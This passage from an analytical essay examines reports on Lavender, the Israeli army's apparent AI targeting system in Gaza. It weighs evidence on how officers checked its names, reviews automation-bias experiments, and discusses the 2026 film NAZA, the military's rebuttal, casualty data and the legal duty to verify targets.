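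This is better evidence of general haste than of how officers approved Lavender's names. The 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly adopted the lists. Many of the targets were places, some of which the army had validated before the war. Seventeen minutes is also about 50 times as long as B. said he spent on each name.

A former military lawyer named Cox criticized Elliott's argument in a comment below the article. He wrote that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews and had sometimes prevented a mistake. But he argued that having a lawyer read every file is only good practice where it is feasible, and that a large war may not allow it. He also objected that Elliott had treated anonymous sources as fully accurate, and thought it just as reasonable to conclude that the army was using technology to comply with the law. Elliott replied that many targets in the first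 week were not urgent enough to justify a shortened procedure.

Cox is right that the absence of a lawyer does not prove that nobody checked the evidence, since an intelligence officer can examine it without one. But B. was describing the intelligence officer's part of the work, which he said had shrunk to listening for a male voice. Cox's general warning about anonymous sources does apply to B.

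Elliott's distinction between rules and practice leaves open whether the army authorised the short check or officers adopted it on their own. B. called it the protocol, and Abraham's other sources said that the army had authorised it. If so, a wartime instruction had replaced or suspended the written rule for junior targets, and whoever issued it is responsible. If officers shortened the check on their own, the army could truthfully say that its rules required more and that it had never permitted the short check. No such wartime instruction is public, and the army has not named a date on which it tightened or relaxed the review of names.

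Senior army officers debated whether the recommendations of AI systems received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of a Washington Post investigation. A writer for RUSI had at first argued that the Gospel played only a limited role in targeting, but concluded after the reports about Lavender that the evidence pointed to a use of AI that favored speed over accuracy.

Mimran and Dahan say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers review the machine's proposals in a "target room", and Mimran adds that they sometimes send targets back. Figures on rejected names would help more than further descriptions of this procedure. A rejection rate of one in ten would show that reviewers were exercising independent judgment, but if they rejected only one name in a thousand from a list that the army itself believed to be 10 per cent wrong, the review was a formality. The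 army must have had some record of rejections, at least for targets that reached the target room, but it has not published one.

### Experiments on people who check machine advice

Psychologists have studied for decades how people behave when a machine gives them an answer. They call it **automation bias** when someone relies on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and **algorithm aversion** when someone rejects its advice despite good reason to follow it. Several recent experiments have looked for both in simulated military decisions.

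The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

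The participants were members of the public, and Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that military personnel would do this task differently. Kahn and two colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university.

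In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. On either measure, cadets followed bad advice about half as often as civilians.

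The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets differed from the civilians in too many ways to credit the result to military training alone.

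Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates people's distrust. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which roughly 520 came with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would be counted as rejecting the advice.

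The result most relevant to Lavender may be that the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. This information made little difference to the civilians. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it makes the quality of the test very important. Officers who had heard that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate had a reason to defer to it, but the strength of that reason depended on the quality of the sample check.

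A high success rate can make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. In B.'s account, officers similarly dropped their early checks after finding that the machine was usually right.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported the highest rates of deference. Their participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

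In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They reversed 58.3 per cent of the identifications it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before hearing from the robot to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. In the second, 423 people did the task online with one of three virtual robots. They reversed 67.3 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

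It was reasonable for these participants to change their minds. They were unsure of what they had seen, rating their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been more confident at first than those who changed them. The participants did not know that the robot's answers were random, and they could not learn this during the task because nobody told them whether they had been right. An officer approving names in Gaza was in a similar position, because he would seldom find out whether the man he had approved was a militant.

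Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Their percentages do not estimate how often an Israeli officer would have deferred to Lavender. According to the army's reported check, Lavender's answers were also far from random, so deferring to it would often have produced the right result.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller study in a setting closer to military life. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five options in a war dilemma, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After their adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the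 62 changed their choice. The share was almost the same with the robot (49 per cent) as with the human (48 per cent).

The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, the study can show that advice influenced the cadets but not that they trusted the adviser too much. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if a human adviser influences people as much as a robot does, replacing Lavender with a confident human colleague would not by itself make an officer's judgment more independent.

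### From volunteers in a simulation to officers in a war

Experiments with civilians can show that people commonly give up a correct judgment when a machine disagrees, especially when they are unsure, but not how often trained officers do so. The West Point results suggest that figures from the general public may be too high for soldiers, at least on a task they are good at. An experienced intelligence officer also knows things about Gaza that could give him reason to doubt a score, whereas a student looking at an unfamiliar picture has almost nothing else to go on.

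Other differences have the opposite effect. The cadets were students who identified aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody died if they were wrong. B.'s superiors were shouting for more targets, and he and his colleagues had recently lost people they knew. None of these experiments reproduced that pressure or grief, and the researchers could not ethically have done so in full.

The largest difference is that participants in all four studies made their own judgments before receiving any advice, while B. saw Lavender's output first. The researchers could therefore see whether participants abandoned a judgment. By B.'s account, the protocol never required him to decide whether the man was a militant, so he could have approved every wrongly flagged man on the list without any automation bias.

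Kahn and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that if an army instructs its staff in its standard procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with decisions made high up in the organisation, not with the operator. On B.'s account, training officers to be more sceptical would have made little difference unless the army had also given them time to examine the evidence and required them to do so.

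Holbrook and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to make people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. Another research group found that such measures reduced excessive trust in AI among people planning healthy meals. With Lavender, an officer could have read a file and recorded his own view before seeing the score. The army could also have tested the approval step by adding the names of known civilians to the lists and counting how many the officers rejected. Officers using the check that B. described would have rejected the women but approved all the men.

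## How far later testimony and records support the 2024 report

Nearly two and a half years after his article on Lavender, Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary he directed with Rachel Szor (some outlets spell her name Shor). The title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. According to La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), the festival's official entry, the Guardian and JW Films produced it.

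### What the film adds about Lavender

In *‘NAZA’* (2026), an essay +972 Magazine published on the day of the premiere, the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers. The essay is mainly about how much the soldiers knew about the civilians the army was going to kill, and it does not mention Lavender by name.

Xu Lijing's Chinese magazine profile, *What Did the Israeli Directors Accused of "Treason" Film?* (2026), summarises the film's account of how targets are chosen. According to the film, a program analyses how known Hamas members use their phones, then searches tens of thousands of monitored phones for numbers with similar patterns, and the army attacks the owners at night. Xu names Lavender as one of the systems the interviewees discussed.

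This is the method that Abraham's sources described in 2024, but the number of phones is different. The sources said that Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If it had flagged 37,000 people from, say, 90,000 phones, it would have picked about two in five. Either the film describes a narrower search than the article does, or the number changed between the interview and the Chinese summary.

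In this account, Xu does not explain who the known Hamas members were or how the army had identified them. Xu also gives no error rate and does not describe how officers approved a name. On these three questions, the film, as Xu and its directors describe it, adds little to the 2024 report.

In their essay, the directors write that intelligence staff knew the homes they were "incriminating" were full of families. In the army's strict sense, officers incriminate people, not houses. If staff also used the word for preparing a house for attack, Colonel Yoav's phrase "previously incriminated people" is weaker evidence that an analyst had examined everyone on his unit's training list. But the directors may just have been using the word loosely.

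The essay also describes an officer who, in hundreds of cases, knew that a family was going about ordinary life, with a man talking to his wife or a baby crying, and then approved the bombing. If he knew this from listening in, some officers heard much more than the few seconds of a male voice that B. described, which would have helped them work out who was in the house. But longer listening would not necessarily have exposed a wrong label, because a man's conversation with his wife seldom indicates whether he belongs to Hamas.

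The directors add that in many cases the target turned out not to be there. The army can make this mistake about a man's location even when it has correctly identified him as a militant.

Some of the 24 may know more about the training than these descriptions suggest. The festival's synopsis describes them as people who "designed and operated" the systems, and The Film Verdict, a review site, says they range from technicians to members of elite groups. Only one source in the 2024 report had worked with the team that trained Lavender. A second person from that team could confirm or contradict his claim about civil defence workers. That would be more useful than testimony from more officers who had only used the system's output.

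### How independent the film is

The film has 24 witnesses and the article had six sources, but the two groups may overlap. The directors write that they published some of the testimony "almost immediately" in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. Abraham therefore interviewed between 24 and 30 people for the two projects, depending on how many of the article's sources also appear in the film.

A new witness interviewed after April 2024 may not be independent, because anyone in Israeli intelligence could have read Abraham's article by then and might repeat parts of it without realising. A description of the check for a male voice would therefore be much better evidence if it was given before publication. The directors' essay says that the interviews took place over three years but does not date them individually.

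The same journalist, Abraham, also chose whom to approach, what to ask and what to use. This could bias the result even if every interviewee told the truth, because officers who thought the checks were thorough had less reason to talk to him. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham says that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others talk openly because they think everything the army did was justified. This partly answers the concern, because agreement about a procedure among people with such different motives is harder to attribute to a shared grievance.

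Viewers of the film cannot easily make this comparison. The directors write that some interviewees spoke out of guilt or shame, and others even out of pride. The directors say they chose not to dwell on these motives, to keep attention on the victims.

Raviv Drucker, a journalist at Israel's Channel 13, questioned Abraham about verification a few days after the premiere. According to Xu, Drucker asked whether anyone had confirmed who the 24 were and whether outsiders could check the cases they described. Abraham replied that all the identities and individual cases had been verified, and that Guardian editors had reviewed the raw material.

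If so, the people in the film are probably not impostors. But confirming that a man served in an intelligence unit shows only that he was in a position to know something, and he may still misremember a percentage or a procedure. Confirming an air strike also adds little, because even a strike that happened exactly as he described does not show how the dead man's name got onto a list.

### The military's rebuttal

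The military's position on the interviewees changed. On 11 September the IDF said nobody could verify who they were, "including whether they served in the IDF". On 24 September a military official placed all of them in the first stage of a seven-stage targeting process (i24NEWS, *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, 2026). If the military did not know who they were, it could only have inferred this from what they reportedly said. The military had not seen the full film and was relying on viewers, press coverage and a representative who had attended a screening.

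Reports also differ on whether the army was investigating. *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported on 15 September that a military probe was examining testimony from Unit 8200 and the possible use of classified material. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) cites a Haaretz report that the army had not begun an investigation, because its officials had not seen the film. The concern about leaks suggests the army thought some of the testimony could be genuine, although it would probably have looked into the matter either way.

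The official's seven stages are more detailed than the army's earlier descriptions of its procedure. The table's last column is an inference about what each stage could do for a man the army had wrongly identified as a militant.

| Stage | What happens, according to the official | Chance to catch a wrong identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | Analysts gather and cross-reference intelligence | Good, if they examine the evidence on the man |
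| 2. Verification | A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target | Good, if he does the same |
| 3. Planning | Other staff choose the weapon, timing and desired effect | Very small |
| 4. Legal review | Independent military lawyers assess the plan | Depends on whether they see the underlying intelligence |
| 5. Command decision | A commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage | Small, if he accepts the identification |
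| 6. Real-time check | Staff look at further surveillance or intelligence before the strike | Possible, if something unexpected turns up |
| 7. Review | A separate unit assesses the outcome | Too late for him, but useful for later cases |

The military issued its formal rebuttal on 1 October, arguing mainly that former intelligence personnel know only the early, limited stages and speculate about the rest. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) gives the military's example of an interviewee who remembers a high initial estimate of civilians near a target but does not know about precautions that planners added later.

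This objection is strong against testimony about how many civilians a commander agreed to kill. It is much weaker against testimony about Lavender's labels, because a data team trains the system and officers set the threshold before planners or lawyers are involved. The military's third point, as Ben Kimon reports it, is that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, so intelligence staff are the people who would know how identification worked. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports the military's complaint that the film leaves out planners, legal advisers and commanders. Interviews with them would have improved the film's account of strikes but probably not its account of the training data.

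The second stage is the exception, because if all 24 were analysts in the first stage, they would not necessarily know how the separate officer verified their work and might have wrongly assumed that nobody did. The same could be true of Abraham's sources in 2024, but B. described approving names himself. If he was the second-stage officer, the verification consisted of the 20 seconds he spent listening for a man's voice. If he worked in the first stage, somebody else looked at the name after him, and his account leaves out a safeguard. The military has not said which stage he worked in, and the official did not explain how long verification took in the autumn of 2023 or what evidence it required.

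In its rebuttal, the army also changed its description of Lavender slightly. In 2024 it denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. In 2026 it said that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike", but one that assists intelligence analysts. Both times the army denied that the names had already been approved, but Abraham's sources had not claimed that they were. The sources said that Lavender supplied names, which officers then approved almost automatically. A list of people awaiting approval would fit both the military's wording and the officers' accounts.

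In a broader denial, the official told i24NEWS that the army does not use AI to produce lists of targets, which would contradict the officers unless he meant lists of approved targets. The formal response was that AI had never "independently" selected targets, which still allows for a system that proposes names for a person to accept. According to i24NEWS, the military also denied that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets that the army then struck. This denial covers both how the targets were generated and how many were struck. Abraham's 2024 article gave 37,000 as the number of people flagged, not struck, so the denial could be true even if Lavender had flagged all of them.

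### The Guardian's reply

The Guardian had already defended the film in mid-September, saying that the testimonies are genuine and deserve a hearing, as quoted in Walla's Hebrew article *The Publisher Comes to NAZA's Defence* (2026). After the military's formal response, the newspaper said it was "false" to present the 24 participants as junior officers and that the investigation relied on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's *After the IDF's Response*, also in Hebrew.

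Seniority matters less for testimony about the labels than for testimony about strikes, because a junior programmer may have entered some of the training list and a general may never have seen it. It would help more to know how many of the 24 worked with Lavender, in what jobs and in which months.

The figure of more than 100 sources does not show how many support any one claim. The film covers air strikes, civilian casualties and shootings near aid sites, so it could have only one source on how the data science team defined an operative.

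The classified documents could be more important than the testimony, because an order or a test report from 2023 does not depend on anyone's memory. The military objected that the film cites no directives or records from the time. Both sides could be right if the journalists used documents to check testimony but did not show them on screen. A record of the sample check would settle whether the reviewers looked for membership of Hamas's military wing or only affiliation with Hamas, but the Guardian has not published one.

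### Criticism from outside the army

Much of the outside criticism concerns collateral damage. Gabriel Colodro makes the most substantial case in *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an article from the news agency The Media Line that appeared in The Jerusalem Post. He argues that calculating how many civilians a strike will kill is not evidence that the army was trying to kill them, since a commander who wants to limit the harm has to estimate it first. He also notes that an officer in Abraham's 2024 article said bombing was subject to an examination of collateral damage, and that the army did not carry out some attacks on suspected junior operatives.

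Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert whom Colodro interviewed, gives an example in which software that models a blast could save lives. The air force can hit a building from two directions. From one side the blast would reach another building, and from the other it would reach only open ground. Zehavi (2026) similarly argues in *The truth about 'Naza,' or collateral damage* that the filmmakers misread the army's efforts to prevent civilian casualties.

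These arguments are reasonable about intent, but they leave open whether the man inside the building was a militant. If software estimates that a strike will kill one militant and two civilians, but the man is really a rescue worker, the correct estimate is three civilians and no militants, however well the software models the blast.

In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the filmmakers of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and of making unsubstantiated claims about cases at the International Criminal Court. She was writing for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias in the media. People outside the production can check excerpts from a president's speech against the full recording, but they can't do the same for an anonymous interview, so if she is right about Herzog, viewers have more reason to want the full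 interview transcripts. That would justify caution about everything in the film, including Lavender, but it would not show that any particular statement about the system was wrong.

The army's complaint that the film gives no dates, locations or named targets matters more for the labels, because outsiders cannot test a claim of mistaken identity without a name. If reporters had the name of a man Lavender flagged, they could ask his family and colleagues what he did and check whether Hamas death notices honoured him as a fighter. The filmmakers may have left out these details to protect their sources, since the army could use the date and place of a strike to work out who had been on duty.

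### What other reporters found

Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who writes about the Israeli military's use of technology, says in *Kill Lists* (London Review of Books) that her own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" in Gaza. She describes Lavender as providing "a list of people to be approved for assassination", which supports the view that the system produced names before a person approved them.

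She writes that the Gospel is meant to determine where the people on Lavender's list live, whereas Abraham's sources said that it marks buildings from which militants operate. Perhaps the army used the Gospel in both ways, or one of the writers simplified. The difference at least suggests that she was not just copying his account.

She also quotes a man called David, whose unit assembled targeting lists that the air force used to justify assassinations. He said his commander "felt he needed to show some kind of success" to keep the support of the military leadership. B. had also described superiors shouting for more targets. Such pressure affects labels as well as thresholds, because a broader definition of an operative makes it easier to report many of them.

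Two newspaper investigations from December 2024 support Abraham's report more specifically. The Washington Post's supports his account of the scores and features, and the New York Times's supports his account of the decision to pursue low-ranking fighters. Both newspapers did their own reporting but relied heavily on unnamed officers, and readers cannot tell whether any of those officers had also spoken to Abraham.

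These reports make it considerably more likely that Lavender existed in roughly the form Abraham described, but they give much less support to his most specific claims. A source who knows that the army scored people by their chat groups may not know whether the training data included civil defence workers, or what the reviewers counted as correct when they arrived at the 90 per cent figure.

### The database of named fighters

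In August 2025 Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of the Guardian reported on a classified database kept by the military intelligence directorate. They had obtained its figures as of that May. This is a different kind of evidence from an interview, although Abraham was again one of the reporters. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, which AURDIP, a French academics' association, reposted from +972, gives the main numbers.

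| Entry in the database | People |
|---|---|
| Operatives of Hamas | 34,973 |
| Operatives of Islamic Jihad | 12,702 |
| Certainly dead | 7,330 |
| Probably dead | 1,570 |
| Senior Hamas operatives | 750 |

The first two numbers add up to 47,675, but they cover slightly fewer people because the army listed some under both groups. The army believed it had killed about 8,900 of these people, nearly all of them junior. It thought the dead included between 100 and 300 of the 750 senior Hamas operatives.

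According to the +972 report, the database drew on the groups' own internal documents, which the army had acquired and the journalists could not verify. In Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025), a military spokesperson partly confirmed this, saying that the army cross-referenced documents from armed groups with other sources to estimate how many militants it had killed. He also said the published figures were wrong and did not reflect the information in the army's systems, but the quoted statement gives no alternative figures.

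The 34,973 Hamas names are not necessarily the same people as the 37,000 whom Lavender reportedly flagged. The numbers come from different dates, and the 37,000 reportedly included suspected members of Islamic Jihad. A name in a captured membership file also has a different origin from one that a program picked out because of someone's phone calls. No published evidence shows that Lavender supplied entries to this database or that the database supplied labels to Lavender.

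A list of 37,000 could be 90 per cent correct only if Gaza had at least 33,300 operatives. The database contains more than 47,000 names, so the reported precision was at least arithmetically possible, assuming that the entries are right and that most of these people were already members in the autumn of 2023. Anyone who joined during the war could be in the 2025 figures despite not yet being an operative for Lavender to find.

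If B. was right that the army had not known who the junior operatives were, its knowledge had changed greatly by May 2025, when senior operatives made up only about 2 per cent of the Hamas names in the database. Training on this list would not have biased a system towards commanders, as training on a pre-war list may have. But the list would have been little use for the strikes of October 2023 if the army found most of the documents during its ground invasion, which began later that month.

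### How the army could have used the database to test Lavender

Captured membership records would allow a better test than asking reviewers for their opinion. Suppose the army takes 400 random names that Lavender flagged in October 2023 and finds 280 of them in records it captured later. If the matches and the records are right, at least 70 per cent of the flagged people were members.

The other 120 might be civilians, or they might be members whose records the army never found. To estimate how many were members, the army needs to know how complete the records are:

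precision = share of flagged people found in the records / share of members in the records

The estimate is 87.5 per cent (0.7 / 0.8) if the records contain 80 per cent of all members, and 100 per cent if they contain only 70 per cent. Elkan and Noto used the same correction for their incomplete list of proteins. It depends on a similar assumption, that the flagged members are as likely as other members to appear in the records.

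The test would also have practical difficulties. Many people in Gaza share a name, so the army would need identity numbers or dates of birth to avoid false matches. It would have to exclude any records it had used to train Lavender. A membership file might also include Hamas's cooks and accountants, which would revive the dispute about who counts as an operative. Still, the army could have done most of this on a computer in a few days, and it has not published any such comparison.

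### Why casualty figures cannot measure Lavender's precision

The journalists used the database to estimate how many of the dead were civilians. Israeli attacks had killed about 53,000 Palestinians at the time of the figures, according to the Guardian passage that Briefly's *Revealed* reproduces. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) puts the civilian share at 83 per cent, since the 8,900 named fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead.

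A reader might conclude that Lavender was wrong five times out of six. That does not follow, because most people who die in an air strike on a house are not its target. Suppose that every strike kills the man whom the army was aiming at and, on average, k other people, all of them civilians. If p is the share of the targets who really were militants, then

militant share of the dead = p / (1 + k)

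Very different values of p can give the same result.

| Targets who were militants | Other people killed per strike | Civilian share of the dead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 83% |

In the first row, the army never misidentifies anyone and kills five bystanders per strike. In the last row, half of its targets are civilians, but it kills far fewer bystanders. The death toll alone would not be enough to tell these cases apart. These strikes are hypothetical, and the real total also includes people killed in ground fighting, by artillery fire and in attacks on buildings that were not aimed at a particular person. Xu writes that, according to interviewees in *NAZA*, the AI targeting system led to tens of thousands of civilian deaths, but nobody has published a count of deaths broken down by which system proposed the target.

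The 83 per cent civilian share is uncertain. Israel Hayom objects that the army marks a fighter as dead only after identifying him by name, and that in thousands of strikes it could not identify everyone it killed. The calculation counts those unidentified fighters as civilians. This is a good objection. If the army had killed 15,000 fighters instead of 8,900, the civilian share would have been 72 per cent.

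Other errors could mean the civilian share was higher. If the army had wrongly listed one in ten of the 8,900 as an operative, the share would have been 85 per cent. If none of the people marked as "probably dead" had died, and no other fighters had, it would have been 86 per cent. Wrongly listing people as operatives is the kind of mistake that matters for Lavender, but a one-in-ten error rate changes that share by less than two percentage points, so even a perfect count of the dead would be a poor way to detect bad labels.

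The reasoning could also be circular. Suppose Lavender flags a rescue worker, an officer approves the name and the army kills him. If staff then enter him in a database as a dead operative because he was an approved target, the entry does not confirm that he was an operative. The database would be an independent check on that strike only if the entry were based on Hamas's own files or other evidence that did not come from Lavender.

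In its January 2025 reply to the New York Times, the IDF argued that strikes should be judged by how much civilian harm the army expected beforehand, not by their results. That may be the right way to judge a commander, who can act only on what he knows. But measuring the error rate of a system like Lavender requires finding out afterwards who the flagged people were.

The army may have a unit that could do this. The military official told i24NEWS that a unit separate from the earlier stages reviews the outcome after a strike. If it does so after every strike, its files would be a much fairer sample than the hundreds of incidents that the army says it has reviewed. For each man, the unit would also need evidence that Lavender had not used. The official said only that the unit assesses outcomes and reports on them.

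## How lawyers judge the labels and the checks

Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers knew and did beforehand, as the IDF argued in its reply to the New York Times. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it kills the wrong man, but attackers who don't seriously try to find out who a man is can break the law even if he is a militant. For Lavender, the legal question is what the army had to establish about a man before approving his name.

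### The presumption and the duty to verify

The two most relevant rules of international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian.

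Israel has not joined the protocol, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. The duty to verify is probably one of these rules and applies both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, according to Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025). This matters because lawyers disagree about which kind of war the war in Gaza is, although it is at least a war against an armed group, as Just Security notes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, also treats the duty as customary in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), which largely defends the two systems.

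States agree less about the presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities, and careful verification before an attack if there was doubt.

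"Doubt" cannot mean any doubt at all, because then no army could ever attack a fighter out of uniform. Schmitt's standard is reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a lawful target. Wolf asks what probability would be enough, but neither Wolf nor the protocol gives a number.

### Affiliation, membership and combat function

In describing the sample check, Abraham refers to people's "affiliation with Hamas", which is not a legal test. An army may attack members of an organised armed group, and it may attack civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). Besides its armed wing, Hamas runs schools, courts and a police force. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Non-State “Mixed Groups”*, Schmitt writes that an army may attack members of such a group who are outside its overall armed organisation only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

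Lawyers disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires a **continuous combat function**, a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. Israel and the United States reject this requirement. So does Schmitt, who argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Hamas* (2023) that someone who handles logistics in Hamas's fighting wing should not be better protected than an Israeli soldier with the same job. On this view, anyone who formally belongs to the fighting wing counts as a member.

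The ICRC answers that a state enlists its soldiers and puts them in uniform, but outsiders can rarely tell who has joined an irregular group. In its guidance, it therefore warns against inferring membership from abstract affiliation or family ties, because these can easily mislead. That warning applies to any system that scores people partly by whom they know, whichever definition of membership the army uses.

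Israel's position has shifted. The 2006 judgment allowed attacks only on people who take a direct part in hostilities, but the government's report on the 2014 Gaza war adopted formal membership as the test.

The table applies three standards to people whose jobs are fully known. It includes the cook because the two legal tests disagree only about him.

| | Affiliated with Hamas | Formal member of the military wing | Continuous combat function |
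|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer who does only police work | Yes | No | No |
| Civil defence worker who does only rescue work | Yes, as an employee of its government | No | No |
| Junior fighter | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he fights regularly |
| Cook in the military wing | Yes | Yes | No |

Police officers are the hardest case in practice. An officer may also serve in the military wing, which would make him a lawful target under the formal test. After the war of 2008–09, Israel argued that Hamas's internal security forces were part of its armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the Gaza police were a civilian agency, although it accepted that many officers had come from armed groups. Unless the whole force belongs to the armed group, the army needs evidence about the particular officer or his unit beyond the fact that he is a police officer.

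A rescue worker who digs people out of rubble is not taking a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I also gives civil defence staff specific protection, which they lose under Article 65 only if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their proper tasks and ignore a warning. That article does not bind Israel as a treaty rule, and its status as customary law is less clear, but the rescue worker is a civilian in any case.

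If the rescue worker drives ammunition to fighters, the army may attack him while he does so. The ICRC's guidance sets three criteria for direct participation, all of which must be met, and one is that the act must directly cause the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) describes the usual standard for direct causation as "one causal step". Schmitt's standard is somewhat broader and includes any activity that contributes relatively directly to Hamas's military capability, such as warning it that soldiers are approaching. Under either standard, helping Hamas "with all sorts of things", as one of Abraham's sources put it, is too vague to establish direct participation or rule it out, and the army would have to know what the man did and when.

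A junior fighter is a lawful target even when he is asleep at home, although the army must still weigh the expected harm to his family and neighbours. If he joins the fighting only occasionally, the ICRC's view is that he may be attacked only while he is taking part.

The dispute between the ICRC and its critics makes little difference for the people the insiders mentioned. Both sides would protect an ordinary policeman or rescue worker, and both would allow an attack on a regular fighter. A list based on affiliation includes more people than either side would allow to be attacked.

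### The label as a legal decision

Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral researcher in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that most legal commentary on Lavender had overlooked the engineers. She says that choosing whose data to label "Hamas operative" and deciding that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough were technical but legally crucial choices. She adds that if the army updated the system during the war, engineers were probably still labelling data then.

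Wolf's analysis helps explain why the law covers such choices. He divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages: deciding which class of people the army may attack, choosing a method and features for recognising them, classifying individuals, and identifying and locating them. He argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian. He compares this to an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a military target, but then wastes that care by bombing from so high up that its pilots hit a similar building.

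The training labels fall between two of Wolf's stages. He assumes that people decided Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives were lawful targets as they would have without AI, and he does not examine that decision in detail. But if a data science team then labelled civil defence workers as operatives, the system learned to recognise a different class of people from the one the lawyers had approved. A lawyer who reviewed only the written definition would not have found this problem.

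Adding a rescue worker to a training list does not in itself breach the presumption of civilian status, because nobody has attacked him. But it makes the score weaker evidence against other people, since a man with a high score may only resemble a rescue worker. An officer who knew this would have more reason to doubt the man's status.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots contrasts the presumption of civilian status with a system that ranks a whole population as potential targets. The two conflict when a score is enough to make someone a target. But an army can also use the ranking to decide whose files to read first, and still treat each person as a civilian until an analyst finds evidence against him. Used this way, Lavender would be compatible with the presumption even if many of its labels were wrong, although analysts would waste time on the wrong files.

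### Whether an error rate can verify one person

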